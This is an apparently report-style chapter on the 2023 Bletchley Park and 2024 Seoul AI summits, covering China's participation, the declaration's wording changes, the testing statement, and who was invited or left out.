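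The initiative covers more ground than the British agenda did. In it, China called for action against misuse of AI by terrorists and organised criminals, and called on countries to avoid discrimination based on ethnicity, belief or gender. China opposed disinformation, the illegal collection of personal data, and the use of AI to intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". It also supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

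China was thus willing to mention discrimination and privacy in an international document, at least as matters of principle. The initiative does not address biological weapons, one of Britain's main worries, or governments that use AI to watch their own citizens. The passage on ethnic discrimination is hard to reconcile with the reports of AI-assisted repression in Xinjiang that critics of the invitation had cited.

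The initiative's most confrontational part is about the United States and its allies, though it does not name them. China opposed technological monopolies and "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". The passages of Wu's speech quoted by ITPro and by Coulter and colleagues do not include these complaints. If he left them out, he gave the summit a more polite version of the initiative than Beijing had published.

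The British chair's summary mentioned the initiative once, in a list of national and regional efforts that also included a South Korean proposal and the African Union's work on a continental AI strategy. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention it.

### Chinese researchers and companies

On 31 October, the UK government confirmed that attendees would include the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, and Concordia AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* reported that its chief executive, Brian Tse, attended.

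After the opening session, participants held eight roundtables over the day. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, chaired the one on unpredictable advances in AI. This was a prominent role for a Chinese researcher, since ministers from Canada and Singapore chaired two of the others. The summary of Zeng's roundtable in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) accepts that open models have benefits such as transparency, but warns that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its developer has released it openly.

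Wu's speech that morning had a very different emphasis. Zeng was reporting a group discussion and may not have shared its view, but ITPro quoted him raising similar doubts in his closing remarks. He said that his generation of computer scientists had gained a lot from open-source software, and asked whether the same approach could continue with large AI models. He also suggested that every country should have something like an AI safety institute, and that the institutes should form a network. Beijing's counterpart to those institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) mentions in its history of the association that senior Chinese figures were at Bletchley Park.

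Other Chinese scientists had gone further before the summit. On 26 October, a group of 24 researchers released *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which the journal *Science* published the following May. Four of them worked at Chinese universities, the best known being Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The group warned that people might irreversibly lose control of future autonomous systems. It wanted governments to require developers to register frontier models and to evaluate the models for dangerous capabilities. It also wanted large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

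Yao had also helped convene a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists at Ditchley Park, another English country house. According to Concordia AI, the meeting's joint statement called for "clear red lines" and for shutting down any AI system that crossed them.

Drexel found the paper surprising because Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions and demands. He suspected that the Chinese signatories had cleared it with officials first. If so, Beijing might be genuinely worried about advanced AI, or might see other advantages in joining the discussion, such as gaining time for its own developers to catch up. Two of the four, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, sat on an expert committee on AI governance at Wu's ministry, which gives some support for a link with the government. That does not make the paper government policy, though, and China did not endorse compulsory registration or a spending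 target in anything it signed at Bletchley Park.

### The Bletchley Declaration and its October draft

Governments had agreed on the Bletchley Declaration before the summit opened, according to Gale and Xing. In the Bloomberg article *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted a draft dated 16 October that had gone to the summit's participants. Officials hoped to settle the final wording by 25 October, the day before Dowden said publicly that China had accepted its invitation.

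The UK government published the final version as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It keeps much of the draft's structure but differs in several phrases.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text of 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of possible harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Source of that harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" of frontier models | "the most significant capabilities" of frontier models |
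| Misuse and loss of control | "The most significant of these risks arise" from them | "Substantial risks may arise" from them |
| What loss of control means | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Systems that give developers special responsibility | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |
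| How people develop and use AI | It "must" be safe and responsible | It "should" be safe and responsible |

Sunak kept the phrase he most wanted, as all the governments at the summit, including China's, agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, deliberate or unintentional. They also said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. But the word "dangerous" no longer appeared in the text.

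The passage on loss of control changed the most. The draft described AI systems that might try to gain influence at people's expense. The final text referred instead to "alignment", a technical term for whether a system does what people intend, which could also cover a system that misinterprets its instructions. Governments that thought the original scenario was science fiction could accept this wording more easily.

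There is no public evidence that China asked for the softer language. Its initiative called for AI always to remain under human control, and Wu repeated this at the summit, so China had no obvious objection to the subject. The European Commission does not look like the source either, since Milligan and Deutsch reported that it wanted the text to match the EU's AI legislation, including a focus on cyber attacks and loss of control. Some 28 delegations may have commented on the draft, and the host could also have changed its mind.

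The final text allows countries to classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which fits China's stated preferences well. In its initiative, China had asked for "tiered and category-based management" of AI and for respect for differences in national policy. But the EU was then completing a law that sorts AI systems by level of risk, so it had just as much reason to want this wording.

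The declaration committed China to little in practice. The signatories agreed to identify risks together, develop their own policies, support an international network of safety research and meet again in 2024. They also agreed that developers of the most powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but set no rules for those developers.

The declaration also calls fairness, bias, privacy and accountability "critically important" before it turns to frontier AI. It refers to human rights only in general terms and does not mention state surveillance. Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford University, told Henshall that China was doing leading research on computer vision and using it for surveillance at home, "perhaps somewhat counter to the values" in many of the international agreements it signed. The declaration was general enough for China to sign without addressing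 that surveillance.

### Where Wu was on 2 November

Under the programme for the second day, Sunak would gather "a small group of governments, companies and experts" while Donelan would "reconvene international counterparts to agree next steps". The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) reported that representatives of the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN were due to attend the first of Sunak's two sessions in person, and that Japan, South Korea and Singapore would join by video. China was not in the group, which Britain described as "like-minded".

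The day before, Dowden had explained to Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries would be working together in some sessions, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join". Agence France-Presse was more definite on 2 November. Its report, which eNCA published as *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit*, said Britain had not invited China to the more sensitive discussions that day, most of which were closed to the public. This matched the Guardian's September report of a partial invitation.

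On 3 November, China's science ministry told Reuters that Wu had also attended the second day. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) described the event as "a top-level ministerial meeting". Wu had not appeared in the official handshakes or the group photograph. When Reuters asked why, the ministry referred it to the British department in charge, and a British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries. A journalist had already asked Sunak at his closing press conference why China was missing from the final day. He did not answer directly, but said he had achieved the outcome he wanted, with China engaged in the process.

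Horsfall gave another version in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, a South China Morning Post opinion article on the summit, writing that Chinese officials attended on both days but that Britain did not invite them to one public meeting on the safety and security risks of AI. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2023) said only that Wu had led a delegation to the summit, held on Wednesday and Thursday, and did not specify what he did on each day.

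Wu was very probably at Bletchley Park on 2 November. His ministry said so on the record, and Britain did not deny it. Britain's published lists make it fairly clear that China was not an official member of Sunak's group. Nobody has established which meeting Wu attended, what he said there, or whether he was in the room when other governments discussed testing.

The simplest explanation is that he went to Donelan's meeting, not Sunak's. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) includes summaries of three ministerial roundtables from that day. Dowden chaired one, Donelan chaired another, and Donelan and Cleverly co-chaired the third. The summaries mention ministers but do not name their countries. At Donelan's roundtable, participants discussed nominating experts to advise on the "State of the Science" report, the scientific review that Sunak had proposed in October.

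The chair's summary says that every country at the summit welcomed this report, and it attributes the commitment to work on it together to "digital ministers". A ministers' meeting that included Wu would have been a natural place for China to agree. But countries could also have agreed beforehand, and the Reuters report adds uncertainty because it uses "leaders' meeting" in the headline and "ministerial meeting" in the article without distinguishing between the two.

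Both governments had reasons to be vague. After the row over the invitation, Sunak would not have wanted photographs of a Chinese minister at a meeting for allies. Beijing would not have wanted reports that Britain had sent its representative away after one day. Reuters also suggested that Wu was absent from the photographs because he was junior to the other participants. Sunak's group included the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, and the European Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen.

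### The testing statement

Sunak's second session brought governments together with AI companies and produced the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by Britain as chair on behalf of the participants. The participating governments were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Alibaba and Tencent, which the British government had listed as attending the summit, were not among them.

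Until then, Sunak said in his closing speech, only the companies that developed new models had tested them for safety. Under the statement, governments accepted a growing role in making sure that models were independently tested before and after release. Testers were to look for harmful capabilities, especially those affecting national security, public safety or society. Governments also planned to pay for their own testing capability, exchange staff, and work towards common methods and standards. They would share results with other countries where a company was going to release the model, but only when it was safe to do so.

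All of this was voluntary. Governments "plan" to do most of it, and the testing statement sets no deadlines or penalties. It is still much more specific than the Bletchley Declaration about who should do what, but it covers the dangers in less detail. The declaration mentions catastrophic harm, biotechnology and loss of control, but the testing statement mentions none of these and refers more generally to "national security, safety and societal risks".

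China's ministry declined to tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the statement. China may have refused to join, or Britain may never have asked. Reuters mentioned speculation that Britain left China out of the public events because it wanted a united front and China did not support the agreement. That would explain China's absence from the photographs better than it explains why China had not agreed to the statement. Under the statement, testing would involve collaboration with governments that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". Britain could easily have used the condition of aligned interests to exclude China, although participants also said they would look to work with more countries.

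Some later accounts blurred the difference between the two groups. Carnegie Endowment (2023) said 28 governments had committed to testing models before release, but the statement covers only ten countries and the EU. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the British government's report to MPs, could lead readers to the same mistake. It listed the testing agreement among measures agreed by "an unprecedented range of attendees" without saying which countries had joined, and it did not mention China.

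### Verdicts on China's participation

The British government wanted China's signature because Sunak's team thought any agreement without it would be far less meaningful, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. China did sign, and in an interview with Elon Musk after the summit, Sunak said it was "a good start" that China had signed the same text as everyone else.

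Gill broadly agreed in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, an assessment for the Institute for Government, a British think tank. He wrote that Sunak had achieved his narrow aims and appeared to have "ridden out the controversy" that China's attendance could have caused. Gill thought the results were near the best anyone could have expected two weeks earlier, but he doubted that Britain could go on to lead the creation of an international system that included both the United States and China. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation whose head of AI policy attended the first day, called it "no small accomplishment" to get American and Chinese officials to discuss shared challenges on one stage.

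Jeffrey Ding, who studies China's technological capabilities at George Washington University, considered the invitation important because China and the United States were the two major developers of frontier models, but he did not think they were equals. He told Henshall that ChatGPT sometimes did better than Baidu's Ernie Bot even in Chinese, though Chinese companies were investing heavily to catch up.

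Drexel thought people were reading too much into the summit. He said that anyone who concluded that the United States and China were "coming together on AI" was overlooking that Washington had declared "something close to economic war" on China. He added that American diplomats had often tried to keep common problems such as climate change and space debris separate from the rivalry, but that in their experience China put the rivalry first.

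Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, replied that rivals do not need good relations to cooperate on a particular danger. He cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported during the Cold War. He also doubted that export controls would be enough to govern AI, and hoped that later summits would complement the G7 and direct talks between Washington and Beijing.

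The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that enemies can agree on limits, but it is a poor comparison for China's position on AI. It allowed five countries, including both superpowers, to keep nuclear weapons while the others promised not to acquire them, so Washington and Moscow shared an interest in restricting everyone else. On AI, the United States was trying to restrict China, and Wu had just told the summit that every country had an equal right to the technology. Washington and Beijing might still cooperate to stop terrorists from misusing AI, since both had named misuse as a concern and neither would lose an advantage over the other.

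A year later, Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, judged the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct". He reported that Chinese leaders now repeatedly praised Bletchley's role, and that senior officials, including Premier Li Qiang, had called for measures to prevent loss of human control. Beijing clearly valued attending the summit, but it is harder to credit the summit with China's concern about control. Zhang Jun had already called for human control of AI at the Security Council in July 2023, before Britain had decided to invite China.

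## November 2023: companies, campaigners and developing countries at Bletchley Park

On 31 October 2023 the UK government published the full list of confirmed guests for Bletchley Park. The 120 entries were China and 26 other foreign governments, 40 companies and related bodies, 46 organisations from academia and civil society, and seven multilateral organisations.

The UK government told an MP in January 2024 that the guest list showed who had confirmed before the summit, and it promised a more detailed list. New Zealand had confirmed, but the Bletchley Declaration does not list it among the countries represented. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024. Chile is in the declaration but was not on the guest list.

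### Who was on the list

Because the official headings are broad, the table below groups governments by the UN's statistical regions, which place the Middle East and Türkiye in Asia. It groups companies by headquarters, using a count from *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*, an article on the British technology news site UKTN.

| Group | Number | Rule for the count |
|---|---|---|
| African governments | 3 of 27 | UN region: Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
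| Latin American governments | 1 of 27 | UN region: Brazil (Chile would make two) |
| Asian governments | 11 of 27 | UN region: China, India, Indonesia, Israel, Japan, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Developing countries | 9 of 27 | Countries in those three regions that the World Bank then classed as low- or middle-income |
| American companies and related bodies | 20 of 40 | Headquarters in the United States |
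| Universities | 17 of 46 | Universities and their named schools or centres |
| Campaign or rights groups | 4 of 46 | Independent organisations that mainly campaign or defend rights |
| Trade unions | 0 of 46 | Unions and union federations |

Six of the 11 Asian countries were rich. The nine developing countries were Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Türkiye, and only Rwanda was in the World Bank's poorest group. The multilateral organisations included the European Commission and the Council of Europe but not the African Union. One of the African Union's bodies, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, was listed under academia and civil society.

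UKTN classed 34 of the 40 industry entries as technology companies, 18 of them large and established. The other six included trade bodies such as techUK. A count by headquarters understates American ownership, since Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google. Five companies were from Asia, including the two Chinese ones, one was from Nigeria (Rise Networks), and none were from Latin America.

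Only four of the 46 entries for academia and civil society were campaign or rights groups. They were the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Mozilla Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns mainly about catastrophic risks. A looser definition could add the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which do research but also press publicly for regulation. The 17 university entries cover only 14 universities, because Oxford appears three times and Stanford twice.

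Most of the rest were think tanks, learned societies, funders and research groups, several of which specialised in the safety of advanced AI. The heading also covered the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body whose chair, Matt Clifford, was one of the summit's two organisers. Only six of the 46 had their headquarters in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

### Why there were only about 100 seats

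Clifford said attendance was limited because Bletchley Park is small and the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting, unlike the UN climate conferences. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* reports that he wrote on X of "very tough decisions about invitations". He expected a rough four-way split between ministers, heads of frontier AI companies, academics and civil society. Ministers gave Parliament a similar explanation for the summit's size. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament to a question about BGI, a Chinese genomics company, they added that they had considered national security when choosing guests.

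Clifford applied a stricter test to companies. Because the summit was about frontier risk, he wanted those "building the most powerful models", Tech Monitor reported. He denied that this would let large companies "pull up the drawbridge" behind them. He thought companies with potentially dangerous systems should face more scrutiny, while those with narrower products should be free to innovate.

Critics quoted in the same article were unconvinced. Ryan Carrier, who runs the AI standards group ForHumanity, feared a "closed door, undemocratic meeting with industry". Ekaterina Almasque, a venture capital investor, objected that start-ups would have no say in decisions affecting them.

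A small meeting can be easier to manage and may encourage people to speak frankly, but about 150 people attended this one. The organisers also did not keep to Clifford's test for companies. Sony, Salesforce and the cybersecurity company Darktrace were all on the list, though none was known for building the most powerful general-purpose models. Lack of space explains why Britain had to leave out most of the people who wanted to attend, but not why the list included Sony and no trade unions.

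The organisers applied the test more strictly to the second day's separate guest list. Clifford said Britain had invited nine developers to the session on testing, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), a transcript of a hearing held six days after the summit. Seven of them had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Britain added Mistral, a French company that favours open release, and Elon Musk's xAI. The testing statement names ten companies because it lists Google and Google DeepMind separately.

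Clifford also told MPs that ministers from all 28 countries were invited to the parallel meeting chaired by Michelle Donelan that day, and that China's vice-minister took part. He said Britain had always intended to keep the testing session for like-minded countries. China did not join the testing statement, and neither did any of the nine developing countries, including India, Brazil and Kenya.

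### What Britain offered people without a seat

The government promised that people who could not attend would have other ways to contribute. Its official partners were the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. These partners and other hosts held 24 events in total. The government reported that hundreds of people and organisations had taken part and that ministers had attended most of the events. Members of the public could also put questions to Clifford on X and to Donelan on LinkedIn.

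According to the same report, participants broadly agreed with the summit's focus on frontier risks but raised many others, including deepfakes, financial crime, autonomous weapons, systems that discriminate against people, and job losses, especially in the creative industries. The government said these views had "helped shape the conversation" at Bletchley Park.

The four official events, held on 11, 12, 17 and 25 October, left little time for participants to influence the summit's programme or declaration. The government published the programme on 16 October, before two of the events had taken place, and officials hoped to settle the declaration's wording by 25 October, the day of the last one. The government also described the events as a way to hear "domestic voices", so they did little for people in developing countries.

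Stephanie Hare, a writer on technology and ethics, argued in Hüsch's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection of short expert views from RUSI, that such events could not replace a place at the summit. Those she thought were missing included unions, children's rights organisations, environmental groups, and people who knew about bias in policing and healthcare. She noted that the US Senate had included such people and groups in its first forum on AI that autumn.

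Others organised their own meetings. The AI Fringe, a series of events in London and elsewhere from 30 October to 3 November, was meant to widen the discussion beyond frontier AI and include communities that such debates often overlook. Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, describes in *People's Panel on AI* how members of the public followed the Fringe, discussed what they had heard and wrote recommendations for government and industry.

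### Two letters of protest

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The TUC, the main federation of British trade unions, coordinated it with Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights. According to Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, the signatories wrote that the summit had sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI.

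In their complaint, they linked the guest list to the agenda. They thought the summit was too concerned with remote "existential risks" from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. They preferred to talk about people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm, or whose postcode counts against them when they apply for a loan. They also mentioned biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and small businesses and artists squeezed out by large technology companies.

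The signatories represented far more people than the civil society organisations at Bletchley Park did. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* listed signatories including Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and the International Trade Union Confederation, whose affiliates had 191 million members in 167 countries and territories. Mozilla and AI Now also joined the protest, although both were on the official guest list.

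The second letter, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), came from civil society guests at the summit. They used it on the first day to call on governments to regulate existing harms. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* described the letter as coming from 11 organisations, but the published version has 12 signatories, seven organisations and five individuals named with their institutions.

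This group made more specific demands. It asked governments to enforce existing laws first, then to require independent testing, make companies liable when AI causes harm, and give regulators power to impose sanctions. It rejected voluntary measures. It also wanted researchers to study AI where people actually use it, as well as in laboratories. The signatories, all based in Britain or the United States, admitted that they were "a limited few" and asked for more voices from outside the Global North.

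Officials thought the criticism was exaggerated. Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the split between groups worried about present harms and those worried about existential risk had been "massively oversold". He said that companies also worked on bias and that the civil society guests did not all belong to one camp. The second letter partly supports him, because its signatories included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which specialises in extreme risks.

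That reply does not answer the complaint about who was missing, because a guest list can include several opinions about AI and still leave out the people whose employers use it to manage them. Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, spoke to government leaders and company executives on the second day. In the published text of her speech, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), she called herself "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room" and warned that a few companies controlled the chips, cloud computing and data that large models need.

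Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, defended the guest list in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He accepted that the debate involved far more people than could fit at Bletchley Park, but he had found a wide range of expert views there. He thought the realistic alternative was no summit, since no other country was offering to hold a better one. But he shared part of the critics' concern about the agenda. He recalled that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" while paying too little attention to the software flaws behind everyday data theft, and he worried that they might repeat the mistake with AI.

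### Present-day harms in the room and in the declaration

Present-day harms were on the agenda, although some critics wrote that they were not. The programme that the UK government published on 16 October gave one of the eight roundtables to the effects of frontier AI on society, including bias, elections, crime and global inequality. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had complained in September that the summit's scope was too narrow. By the end of October, he told PoliticsHome that it had widened slightly to include misinformation, after the government received feedback over the summer (*Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit*). This is some evidence that people without control over the invitations could affect the agenda.

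Researchers from the government's new AI Safety Institute opened the roundtables with demonstrations. Clifford told MPs that in one of them, on bias, a model gave less ambitious advice when a user's questions contained hints that they were working class.

The chairs then published short summaries. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, who signed the second letter, chaired the roundtable on society. In her summary, she used the language of catastrophe to describe known risks from frontier AI, calling them "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Similar concerns came up in three other roundtables, those on the roles of national governments, the international community and scientists. The table compares the summaries published by the UK government with the Bletchley Declaration.

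| Concern | Roundtable summaries | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and unfair treatment | A threat to civil rights and equality | "Fairness" and "bias mitigation" among the issues to address; the word "discrimination" does not appear |
| Elections and disinformation | A threat to democracy | Deceptive content, and disinformation that frontier AI may amplify; elections do not appear |
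| Privacy | Governments should clarify how existing rules apply | "Privacy and data protection" among the issues to address |
| Unequal access | The digital divide, global inequality, and inclusion of more regions and languages | The digital divide, and help for developing countries to build their capacity |
| Concentration of power | A warning based on what happened with the internet | Absent |
| Job losses | Absent | Employment appears only as one of the areas where AI is in use and poses risks |
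| Water use, mining and data labour | Absent | Absent |

The declaration therefore mentions several of the harms that worried campaigners. In its paragraph on bias and privacy, governments welcome work in other forums, while their joint agenda at the end is about frontier AI. Britain had proposed a similar division of labour before the summit.

These concerns cannot have entered the declaration through the roundtables, because governments had agreed its wording before the roundtables began. The influence of the companies, academics and campaigners who attended is more likely to show in the chair's summary, which the UK government published on 2 November. The summary is much more direct than the declaration about discrimination, crime and interference in elections. Participants wanted current harms tackled with the same "energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency" as frontier risks,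 and they discussed the harm that biased training data can do. But Britain issued the summary on its own authority as chair, and no other government had to agree to it.

Participants did not resolve what "safety" should cover. Clifford told MPs that one of the hardest questions at the summit was whether bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues. He said he personally considered bias a safety issue.

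### Water, data labour and the limits of an invitation

In a London School of Economics blog post published the week of the summit, University of Cambridge researcher Lehuedé argued that the guest list and agenda took no account of how AI is made. His main example was Cerrillos, a working-class area of Santiago, Chile, where residents were fighting a planned Google data centre that they expected to use 169 litres of water per second during a severe drought. He also wrote about Kenyan workers who earned less than two dollars an hour labelling data, some of it distressing, for AI systems, and about lithium mining that threatened wildlife near indigenous communities in South America.

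Lehuedé also saw this as a difference in research priorities. He belonged to a state-funded group studying the future of AI at three Chilean universities. Almost half of its members worked on environmental questions, and none worked on AI systems that escape human control. He thought China was doing more than Britain to involve developing countries, through its Global AI Governance Initiative and the BRICS study group.

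He overstated how narrow the agenda was by writing that the summit would address only misuse and loss of control, but he was right about the subjects he cared about most. The roundtable summaries mention climate change as a problem that AI could help to solve, and the declaration does the same for climate and biodiversity. Neither mentions the resources AI uses. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, attended the summit and told Scientific American that the main conversations left out harm to data labellers, "the workers who are arguably the most essential to AI development".

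Yet Kenya was invited, and both Kenya and Chile signed the declaration. Their presence was not enough to get data labour and water use into the text. Either government may have raised these problems privately, as the published summaries do not attribute remarks to countries. But a government that wants investment from technology companies may not want to complain about a data centre. The residents of Cerrillos and the labellers in Kenya may also have little influence over what their diplomats say, so inviting their governments is a poor substitute for inviting the people affected.

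### Whether to include developing countries early

Government invitations still have value despite those limits. In the post for GovAI written shortly before the summit, Adan set out five arguments for involving the Global South from the start and weighed them against three for small groups: agreement is easier, the leading companies are concentrated in a few countries, and rules tend to spread outwards.

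The argument from concentration is the strongest of those three for frontier AI, because only a few countries can regulate its leading developers directly. Adan answered that for some dangers, one country's failure can be enough to put every other country at risk. For example, software for designing biological molecules needs relatively little computing power, and a single government might fail to stop the publication of a tool that helps people make biological weapons. A summit about catastrophic misuse therefore has reason to invite many countries, even if development is not on the agenda.

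Adan warned that exclusion can cause mistrust and rival coalitions, and also that early texts can frame the problem in a way that later members dislike. To a poor country, an agreement focused on stopping the spread of dangerous technology may look like an attempt to hold back that country's development. The declaration's support for "development-orientated approaches and policies" shows some effort to avoid this. There is no public evidence of which government asked for those words.

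Adan also argued that developing countries have relevant expertise. They know about problems that richer countries seldom face, and some have a particular role in the industry, such as data labelling. Adan thought it unfair to exclude most of the world from decisions about AI systems, because people in developing countries will also live with the biases, job losses and misinformation that foreign systems cause.

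The Bletchley Park summit partly tests the claim that small groups agree more easily. Britain opened formal discussions in early September, and 28 countries and the EU had agreed a text by 1 November, so having a fairly broad group did not make agreement slow. It may have made the text vaguer, since the more specific plan, on testing, came from the smaller group.

Adan did not say how many developing countries would be enough, or who should choose them. The UK government's published introduction described the guests as a small number of countries and organisations "who have already done thinking in this area". That criterion favours countries with an AI strategy and officials to write one over those with the least capacity. Three African governments also cannot speak for the other 51. Martin expected countries such as Nigeria and Brazil to demand a greater say, and doubted that most of the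 world would accept what might look like "an Anglo-American discussion".

Clifford told MPs that the division between "AI takers and AI makers" had come up often at the summit. Britain and partners including Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation did offer the takers some help, announcing £80 million to support responsible AI in Africa.

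## 2024: a smaller summit in Seoul and a network of safety institutes without China

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, described it as a "mini summit" with lower attendance than Bletchley Park. Britain's only aim at Bletchley had been safety, and the Seoul hosts added innovation and inclusivity. By inclusivity they meant sharing the opportunities and benefits of AI fairly, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*.

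### A session for leaders and a session for ministers

On the first day, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Rishi Sunak chaired an online meeting of leaders, which produced the Seoul Declaration. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the participants as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. These are the same governments that had joined the testing statement at Bletchley Park, and none of them is a developing country. Eleven companies and other private-sector bodies also took part, according to a Korea Times report republished by ANKASAM, a Turkish research centre.

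The leaders promised to "protect and promote democratic values", a commitment that would have been awkward for China to sign. CSIS reported that the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, so it did not have to decide whether to sign.

That meeting took place in Seoul on the second day, and China attended. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release the UK government issued at the close, said that China "participated in-person", with representatives from government, civil society, universities and companies, and "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety". Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative then agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but China did not sign it.

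China did not sign the ministers' statement. It is missing from the lists of signatories in the statement itself and in the British release, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) and The Independent both reported at the time that China had taken part without joining the agreement. At least one later account, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*, wrongly says that Chinese representatives signed. The article is more useful on the hosts' intentions, describing South Korea as cautiously trying to engage China and reporting that Yoon's office hoped this would lead to Chinese leaders taking part in later summits.

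The British release gave no reason for China's decision. A plausible one is that the ministers' statement placed more demands on countries with advanced AI companies. Ministers recognised that they had a growing role in promoting outside testing of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions". This required nothing of Rwanda or Chile, but it could apply to several Chinese companies. Ministers also planned to cooperate through AI safety institutes, and China did not yet have a national one. Human rights language is an unlikely explanation, because the statement refers to human rights in general terms, much as the Bletchley Declaration had, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates accepted it.

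### Who was missing from the list

The UK government's official participant list, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has 50 entries, compared with 120 for Bletchley Park. It lists 20 governments (including the two hosts), three multilateral bodies (the European Commission, the OECD and the United Nations), nine organisations from academia and civil society, and 18 from industry.

Eight governments on the Bletchley list are missing from the Seoul list: Brazil, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Kenya, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. They include the only Latin American government on the Bletchley list and two of the three African ones. But six of the eight signed the ministers' statement, as did Chile and Mexico, which are not on the Seoul list either.

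| Country | Bletchley Park guest list | Seoul participants list | Seoul ministers' statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 countries, including the two hosts, the United States, India and Rwanda | Yes (Britain as host) | Yes | Signed |
| China | Yes | Yes | Did not sign |
| Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria | Yes | No | Signed |
| Chile | No, but joined the declaration | No | Signed |
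| Mexico | No | No | Signed |
| Brazil, Ireland | Yes | No | Did not sign |

The list is therefore a poor guide to which governments took part, even though officials updated it three weeks after the summit. According to its text, the statement is based on the discussion at the ministers' session. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada counted officials from 28 countries there, which fits the 27 signatories plus China. In its published programme, also titled *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the UK government expected 30 countries. Brazil and Ireland would make up the difference, but neither the list nor the statement shows that they came. Some of the other eight may also have joined remotely or signed without sending a minister.

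Brazil, which signed neither document, was the clearest loss. The Seoul hosts had probably invited it, since CSIS wrote that they used Britain's invitation list. Ireland did not sign either document itself, but the EU signed on its behalf.

The Bletchley list had nine developing countries. Counted the same way, eight of the 27 signatories at Seoul were developing countries: India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Türkiye. The participants list alone has five, including China.

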